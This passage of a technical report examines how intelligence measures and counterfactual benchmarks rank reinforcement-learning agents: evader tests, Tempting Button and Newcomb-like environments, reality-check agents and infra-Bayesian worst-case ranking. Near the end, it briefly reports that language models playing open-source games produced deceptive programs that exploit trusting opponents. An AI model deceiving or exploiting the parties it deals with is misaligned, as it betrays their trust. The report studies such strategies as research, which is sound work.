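limits of 1 to 100 steps and continues with $n, 2n, \ldots, 100n$. An agent that never learns to predict one evader with a running time of 40 steps cannot get above level 40, even if it defeats all the others. An agent that guessed at random would stay at level 0, since it would never stop making mistakes. Hibbard mentions a milder version in which an agent passes if it predicts correctly in some fixed share of rounds above one half.

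The list of time limits is arbitrary, and reordering it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two limits repeatedly overtake each other, so that each is far higher than the other for long stretches. Agent A is Hibbard's predictor for the first limit, and agent B is his predictor for the second. An evader can save its heavy computing for the stretches when the second limit is higher, and use them to simulate A and do the opposite of what A predicts. A then keeps making mistakes, while B learns to predict this evader. Swapping the two limits in this construction gives an evader that defeats B but not A. If the first limit comes first in the list, A reaches level 1 and B stays at 0. If the second limit comes first, B reaches level 1 and A stays at 0.

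Such a reversal cannot happen if one limit eventually stays above the other, because an agent that defeats every evader within the higher limit also defeats every evader within the lower one. But the number of levels between two agents still depends on the list, so the size of a lead means little.

In 2021, Alexander and Hibbard published variations on this measure that rank agents by how fast the running times of the opponents they defeat can grow. This can avoid some of the arbitrariness. Running-time limits of $50n$ and $100n$ grow at the same rate, for example, so a machine that runs twice as fast need not change an agent's rank. But two limits that keep overtaking each other have no natural order, so the ranking must leave some agents uncompared or adopt an extra rule to decide between them.

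Hibbard's version for finite-state machines does not use the list. It places an agent at level $m$ if the agent learns to predict every evader with up to $m$ states, and it also records how many steps this takes. The number of evaders grows very quickly with $m$. An evader with $m$ states has $2m$ entries in its table, each with $2m$ possible values, so there are $(2m)^{2m}$ possible tables. For ten states this is about $10^{26}$, far too many to try one by one.

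### Conditions on admissible environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a practical test. They note that under the usual weights, the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95 per cent of the total weight. They also object to Hibbard's minimum program length, because it would exclude the simple tests that weak examinees need. Instead, they set conditions that each environment has to meet.

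An environment must be reward-sensitive, meaning that after any sequence of actions, there are two ways to continue, each at most $n$ actions long, that lead to different total rewards. This excludes heaven and hell, where nothing the agent does makes a difference, and so it excludes first-action environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do not require every mistake to be reversible, since many real environments give no second chance. As a result, a slightly modified hell can pass. Suppose that from a wrong first action on, one action always gives a reward of −1 and the other always gives −0.999. The agent can still affect its reward, but only slightly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that one could set a minimum for the difference.

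An environment must also be balanced. Its rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an agent that acts at random must have an expected total reward of 0. This excludes environments that punish every agent or reward every agent, but not $\nu_\pi$. If there are two actions, and the reward is −1 for matching the copy's action and 1 for not matching it, a random agent matches half the time and averages 0.

They measure complexity with another variant of Levin's complexity, based on an environment's longest response time. If $\nu_\pi$ needs a million steps to work out what $\pi$ would do, this adds about 20 bits to its complexity and divides its weight by about a million. The measure therefore gives the most protection to agents that take a long time to compute their actions.

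The following results, derived here, come from applying these conditions to three punishing environments with two actions. In each environment, the rewards for the target's rivals mirror the target's own.

| Environment | Reward-sensitive? | Balanced? | Extra cost for running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-action environment | No | Yes | Very small |
| Modified hell | Yes, without a minimum difference | Yes | Very small |
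| $\nu_\pi$ | Yes | Yes | Grows with the running time of $\pi$ |

The best protection is Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's scoring method, which draws a finite set of different environments and takes a plain average, so each environment counts once, however probable it was. In a set of 1,000, no single environment can change an agent's average reward per step by more than 0.002, whatever the reference machine. But a designer could choose a reference machine that gives short programs to thousands of variants of $\nu_\pi$, each showing the agent a different constant observation, and most of the set might then consist of these variants. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think that testing an agent in environments that closely resemble earlier ones wastes time, but that similarity between environments would be hard to measure in practice.

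### Opponents as intelligent as the agent

Giving complex environments low weight also removes tests that an examiner might want to keep. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that an environment with intelligent beings in it would be so complex that it would almost never come up by chance. A test based on simple environments would therefore hardly measure social intelligence. They propose inserting other agents into the environments to fix this.

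In *Extended subdomains* (2022), Alexander objects to a later version of this remedy, which selects the other agents at random. Random programs are almost never intelligent, and a method that reliably produced intelligent ones would be nearly as hard to build as general AI. (He adds that the rarity of intelligent programs is an assumption about natural programming languages, because someone could contrive a language in which a single character stands for an intelligent agent.) He proposes using a copy of the examinee as its opponent or partner.

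His theorem concerns any program $F$ that turns an agent $a$ into a test $F(a)$, such as a game with $a$ as the opponent. For each $F$, there is a single extended test $F^*$, about as complex as $F$, in which every agent $a$ performs exactly as it would in $F(a)$. The extended test runs $F$ on whichever agent is taking it. There are infinitely many tests of the form "play against $a$", most of them very complex, but "play against yourself" can be written as a short program.

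In one of Alexander's examples, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself that trains twice on every round. The environment takes 10 or 20 lines of code. He answers the objection that playing against oneself isn't social by arguing that copies with different training can behave very differently. For instance, a test could first train the copy on 50 years of random stimuli.

These tests have a drawback for comparing agents, because they measure how well each agent deals with a copy of itself. Two agents' scores need not agree with the result of a match between them. For example, a weak chess player faces a weak opponent and a strong one faces a strong opponent, so both may win half their games.

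The theorem provides the matching problems that Yudkowsky and Soares sought, at least when the problem comes with a program that builds it from an agent. Let $F$ turn each agent $\pi$ into $\nu_\pi$. Then $F^*$ is the earlier rule that compares each agent with its own copy, so it treats Fiona and Carl equally but does not distinguish between them if both are deterministic. Adding $F^*$ to the test does not remove the original games, including the one built on Fiona's copy.

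## What can a ranking on a counterfactual benchmark show?

An environment can run a copy of an agent only if it has the agent's program, which is easy to get for standard learning algorithms. In 2021 Alexander and colleagues released a library of extended environments and scored several learning agents on it. Such a library is a counterfactual benchmark, because its rewards depend on what an agent would do in situations it isn't actually in. The scores rank the agents, but adding one environment to the 25 that Alexander and colleagues used could reverse parts of the ranking.

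### How the library runs a learner

In the theory, an environment passes an invented history to the agent's program and reads off the action. Practical learners choose an action from the latest observation and their memory, rather than from a whole history, and they update the memory in a separate training step. To find out how a learner would act after an invented history, an environment would have to train it on that history, which would change the learner being tested.

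The library gives each environment an agent class, a template from which it can create as many untrained copies as it needs. The environment that rewards an agent for ignoring rewards keeps one copy and trains it one step per cycle, always with a reward of 0. Some environments can't reuse earlier training this way. For example, one rewards an agent for acting as if its history had happened in reverse order. Each new step belongs at the start of the reversed history, so the environment would have to train a new copy from the beginning in every cycle. Alexander and colleagues found fast versions of 23 of their first 25 environments and replaced the other two.

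The results are valid only if identically trained copies act identically within a run. An agent that keeps its memory in a file may not meet this condition, because training the copy could overwrite the real agent's file.

One environment in the library rewards agents for responding quickly and uses a debugger to count the steps their programs take. Two programs that implement the same policy can get different rewards, so the environment doesn't meet the later definition of a computable extended environment. A score that includes it measures the program as well as the policy.

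### An environment where taking the reward is a mistake

In each round of an environment called Tempting Button, the agent has a 25 per cent chance of seeing a button. If there is a button, pushing it gives a reward of 1 and anything else gives −1. If there is no button, the environment determines what the agent would do if there were one, and gives −1 if it would push and 1 if it wouldn't, regardless of what the agent actually does.

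Alexander and colleagues ran each of four standard learners for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values for actions, and DQN estimates those values with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Agent | Average reward per round | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
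| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | Almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |
| Always push | −0.5 | 100% |
| Never push | 0.5 | 0% |

All four learners do worse than an agent that acts by coin toss, which would average 0. Pushing a visible button brings an immediate reward and no later penalty, so a learner soon learns to push it. This habit lowers its reward in the other 75 per cent of rounds, but its actions in those rounds have no effect on that reward. Alexander and colleagues conclude that an agent could discover the connection only by considering what it would do if there were a button.

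The agents' order depends on how often the button appears. Suppose it appears with probability $p$ and an agent pushes it with probability $q$. The average reward is then

$$p(2q-1)+(1-p)(1-2q)\;=\;(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Always pushing earns $2p-1$ and never pushing earns $1-2p$, so the ranking of these two policies reverses at $p=1/2$. If the learners kept the pushing rates in the table and the button appeared 75 per cent of the time, A2C would come first with 0.498 and PPO last with 0.242. In effect, $p$ is the weight on ordinary rounds and $1-p$ is the weight on hypothetical ones.

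PPO leads because it pushes less often, which doesn't show that it understands its own behaviour better than the others do. A policy of never pushing gets the highest possible score without any learning or self-examination.

When Alexander and colleagues compute an overall score, they also run each environment with all its rewards reversed, so agents that ignore what happens to them total 0. This doesn't help a learner in Tempting Button. In the reversed version, pushing a visible button loses a point, so the learner stops pushing, and the rounds without a button now punish agents that wouldn't push one. A learner that has fully adapted to the immediate reward averages −0.5 in both versions.

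### Which policies can a learner settle on?

A theorem explains much of this failure. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and state changes can depend directly on the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, as well as on the action it takes. One of their examples is a self-driving car that other drivers cut off more often because it is known to be cautious. Extended environments are more general, because they can also react to what an agent would do after a completely different history.

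The theorem concerns value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Let $q_\pi(a\,|\,s)$ be the true value of action $a$ in state $s$ for an agent that otherwise follows $\pi$. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it takes only actions with the highest $q_\pi$. If such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates then become accurate, that policy must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would start choosing it instead.

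In this version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability $x$, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. Taking one box is worth $10x$ on average, and taking both is worth $10x+5$. Taking both is worth 5 more whatever the agent's policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both every time. That policy earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10.

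Tempting Button is also a Newcomblike decision process. Pushing a visible button is worth 2 more than not pushing under every policy, so a value-based learner can settle only on pushing. The theorem therefore covers Q-learning and DQN, apart from any continued exploration. A2C and PPO also ended up pushing most of the time, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Alexander and colleagues report the opposite result for the library's version of Newcomb's problem, where standard learners quickly learn to take only the opaque box. In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) report that unmodified learning algorithms reach what they call the maximum-expected-utility solution.

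The results of Alexander and colleagues and of Bell and colleagues are compatible because their predictors work differently. In Alexander and colleagues' library, the predictor is a copy of the agent with the same training and the same random numbers, so it predicts even the agent's random experiments correctly. The agent always gets \$1,000,000 for taking one box and \$1,000 for taking both, so it can't distinguish the problem from an ordinary environment with two fixed rewards. Bell and colleagues' predictor uses only the agent's probabilities. If the agent nearly always takes one box, an occasional experiment with two boxes usually finds both full. Whether the same learning agent passes or fails "Newcomb's problem" therefore depends on whether the predictor shares its random numbers.

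Every Newcomblike decision process whose rewards and state changes vary continuously with the policy has a strongly ratifiable policy, but learners may never settle on one. Bell and colleagues prove this for a softmax learner, which favours actions with higher estimated values, in a problem with three actions. The only strongly ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose each action with equal probability, but when the learner is near this policy, its choices become less even on average.

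They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win gives 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. In five runs, learners kept switching between moves and took longer each time. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the probabilities of the three moves, the average reward works out as

$$-9\,(rp+ps+rs).$$

The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose every move with equal probability, which earns −3, the lowest value this formula allows. An agent that plays its favourite move 99 per cent of the time and divides the rest evenly earns about −0.09. So a learner does better in this game if it never converges on a fixed policy.

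A learner's settings also affect how well it does. In a variant of Death in Damascus, Bell and colleagues varied how quickly a softmax learner stops exploring, with at least 20,000 runs for each speed. Learners that stopped exploring slowly reliably settled on the best policy, fleeing with probability 2/3, but faster ones often failed to. One softmax learner's benchmark result would therefore be weak evidence about softmax learners in general.

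### A change that affects only hypothetical behaviour

Alexander and colleagues found a way to raise an agent's score in some extended environments without changing what it does in any ordinary one. They call it the reality check. If $x_1$ is the first percept in a history $h$, the reality check of $\pi$ is

$$\pi_{RC}(h)=\begin{cases}\pi(h) & \text{if } h \text{ is possible for } \pi,\\ \pi(x_1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

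The modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action in the history. If it finds one it wouldn't have taken, it repeats its first action forever. This never happens in reality, because its real history contains only actions it did take. The modified and original agents are therefore traditionally equivalent and have the same Legg–Hutter score.

The environment that rewards an agent for ignoring rewards shows how this can help. Sooner or later, a reward leads a learner to take an action that the environment's copy of it, trained only on zero rewards, wouldn't have taken. From then on, the copy's history contains an impossible action, so the copy repeats its first action. The environment now gives a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other, a rule simple enough for most learners to master.

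Alexander and colleagues regard checking one's past actions as a form of self-reflection. But the agent's learning algorithm is unchanged, and the higher reward comes from making its hypothetical behaviour easier to predict. In Tempting Button, the check makes no difference, because the invented history differs from the real one only in its last observation. The agent would still have taken all the past actions, so the copy never freezes. The same is true whenever an environment changes only the latest observation.

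In the 2021 version of the paper, the reality check raised the overall scores of all four learners on the 25 environments. But a basic agent called Simple, which takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the same observation, scored highest. Simple scored 0.757, A2C 0.615 and PPO 0.070, although PPO had done best of the four learners in Tempting Button. Alexander and colleagues attribute Simple's result to the library's lack of sophistication. They also warn against concluding that A2C is more self-reflective than DQN, because they tested only one setting of each and the scores may mostly reflect how well the default settings suit the library.

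The 2022 version builds harder tests by combining extended environments with CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It compares the result to a game with two identical joysticks. Either one moves the cart, but the player is penalized for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been 0. CartPole normally gives a reward of 1 per step, but a step with the wrong joystick gives −1. A second test combines CartPole with the environment that rewards an agent for acting as it would with half its learning rate.

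Alexander and colleagues ran DQN, PPO and their reality checks for 10,000 episodes in each combination and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They report that the reality check significantly improved both learners in both combinations, but they give the results only as learning curves, without a table of numbers. This is good evidence that the mechanism works in a less trivial task. But both combinations use environments for which they had already argued that freezing would help, so the results can't show whether it helps on average over all extended environments.

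The abstracts by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues reflect this limit. In 2021 they wrote that the change seems to increase self-reflection. In the journal version (2022), they claim only that it seems to improve some standard agents in a certain type of extended environment.

### How much weight reverses a ranking?

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that whether the reality check raises the theoretical score $\Upsilon_{ext}$ depends on the reference machine. They divide extended environments into three groups: those where $\pi_{RC}$ does better than $\pi$, those where it does worse, and those where the two do equally well. If the first group dominates the weights, $\pi_{RC}$ should score higher. They then write that $\pi_{RC}$ should score lower if the third group dominates, but they appear to mean the second group, because environments where the agents tie add the same amount to both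 scores.

An environment in the second group could simulate how the agent would act after an impossible history and punish it if it seemed to freeze. Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived, and they know of no natural-seeming environment where $\pi_{RC}$ would generally do worse. They add that nobody knows what it means for a reference machine to be natural.

The weight such an environment would need is easy to calculate. Suppose $\pi_{RC}$ leads $\pi$ by $d$ on the existing benchmark and trails it by $D$ in the new environment. If the new environment gets weight $w$ and the old ones share the rest, the ranking reverses when

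$$w\,D>(1-w)\,d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w>\frac{d}{d+D}.$$

If the new environment gives 1 per step to agents that don't freeze and −1 to agents that do, $D$ is 2. The library also runs environments with their rewards reversed, which would cancel this difference. The difference survives if the environment instead gives agents that don't freeze 1 for one fixed action and −1 for any other, and gives agents that freeze 1 or −1 at random. With either the original or the reversed rewards, a good learner that doesn't freeze then earns nearly 1 per step and one that freezes averages 0, so $D$ is about 1.

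The table applies the formula to the 2021 scores, treating them as average rewards per step.

| Agent | Original score | With reality check | Weight needed if $D=2$ | Weight needed if $D=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 | Already lower | Already lower |

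A 26th environment with an equal share would have a weight of 3.8 per cent. Adding one of either design would put Q-learning and A2C ahead of their reality checks. Three additional environments of the second design would also reverse the result for DQN, and seven would reverse it for PPO. On a reference machine, a single environment with a two-bit program has a weight of 25 per cent.

The standard errors for these learners are all below 0.007, so repeating the experiment with more seeds would give nearly the same scores. But these errors only measure how much the scores vary between runs on the same 25 environments, so they don't show how the scores would change on other environments.

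### Ranking agents by their worst result

An examiner can avoid choosing weights by judging each agent by its worst result. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built agents that plan this way. Where a Bayesian agent averages over possible environments, an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some of them without probabilities and choose the policy with the best guaranteed value. It calculates this value as

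$$\inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)}\big(\lambda\,\mathbf{E}_\mu[f]+b\big).$$

Here $f$ is the total reward, $\mu$ is one possible distribution over histories and $\lambda$ is its scale. The offset $b$ tracks value from outcomes that later observations have ruled out, so that new information doesn't make the agent abandon a plan that was best from the start.

In one experiment, a bandit's first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and its second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm, and may average only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with equal weights on all the possible values would also choose the second arm. The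 comparison therefore shows the effect of a bad prior more than a general weakness of averaging over possible values.

They also tested Newcomb's problem with \$1 in the transparent box and \$10 or nothing in the opaque one. For an agent that takes one box with probability $x$ and a predictor with accuracy $\alpha$, the average reward is

$$10\,\big(x(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big)+1-x .$$

This increases with $x$ when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent switched from two boxes to one at exactly that point. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it compares whole policies, whereas the learners in Bell and colleagues' theorem compare actions and have to discover the rewards. One can't rank the two kinds of agent by their results in Newcomb's problem without deciding how much each should know.

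The clearest test of the worst-case rule is a bandit with a trap. One arm pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm sometimes gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent does. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with someone who knows the true world. Aryal and colleagues report these results for agents that always choose the action they consider best:

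| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with an accurate prior. If nearly all worlds are safe, its caution gives it about 100 times the regret of the Bayesian agent with the accurate prior.

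The figures fit a run of 100 rounds in which the trap goes off 1 per cent of the time. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 9.6 to regret on average, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A bold agent always pulls the arm that usually gives the higher reward, and a cautious agent always pulls the other. The bold agent's average regret is 960 in a risky world and 0 in a safe one, while the cautious agent's is 0 in a risky world and 40 in a safe one. The cautious agent has lower regret on average if more than 4 per cent of worlds are risky.

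If agents are judged by their worst result, the cautious agent wins whatever the percentage, with a regret of 40 against the bold agent's 960. Suppose, though, that the benchmark also includes a third kind of world, where the trap is on the worse-paying arm. Each pull of that arm adds 10.4 to regret, so the cautious agent's worst regret rises to 1,040 and the bold agent wins. The new world reverses the ranking even if it almost never occurs, because the worst-case rule ignores how likely each world is.

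Ranking agents by their worst case is useless for the class of all computable environments. One of these environments gives the lowest possible reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has the same worst-case value. Measuring regret instead doesn't help, because for every deterministic agent, some environment punishes its first action and gives it the highest possible regret. An examiner who judges by the worst case therefore still has to decide which environments to include.

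### Rankings that hold under other weightings

The choice of opponents can have the same effect as the choice of weights. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by submitting programs that could depend on the other player's code. They found cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising strategies, and compared how well the programs did in an evolving population, where a program's success depends on which others are present. For example, a program that exploits trusting opponents could do well in a population full of them and badly among programs that recognise its code and do not cooperate.

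Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore list the environments or opponents it uses and the weight of each. Alexander and colleagues do this for their 25 environments, and they acknowledge that someone could design a library on which the reality check would score poorly.

The remaining recommendations are this report's own inferences. An average alone can't show how easily other weights would reverse a ranking. The reality check raised DQN's score by 0.09. If it helped in some environments and harmed DQN in none, no change in the weights of these environments could put the original agent ahead. But if it added 0.40 to the average in some environments and took away 0.31 in others, increasing the weights of the unfavourable environments by about 30 per cent relative to the others would reverse the ranking. Only separate results for each environment can distinguish these cases, so benchmarks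 should publish them. The library of Alexander and colleagues includes a file with these results.

If results are reported separately, anyone can recalculate the ranking under other weights. One agent's average lead over another is a weighted sum, so an agent that leads under each of several weightings also leads under every mixture of them. Agreement between very different weightings is therefore much stronger evidence than a single average. The test with three language models as reference machines provides evidence of this kind, since the orders were similar, though those machines were not very different from one another.

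A ranking is most secure when one agent dominates its rival across the whole list, because that agent then leads under any positive weights. Even then, the ranking holds only for the listed environments, since someone can always add a buddy environment for the losing agent.
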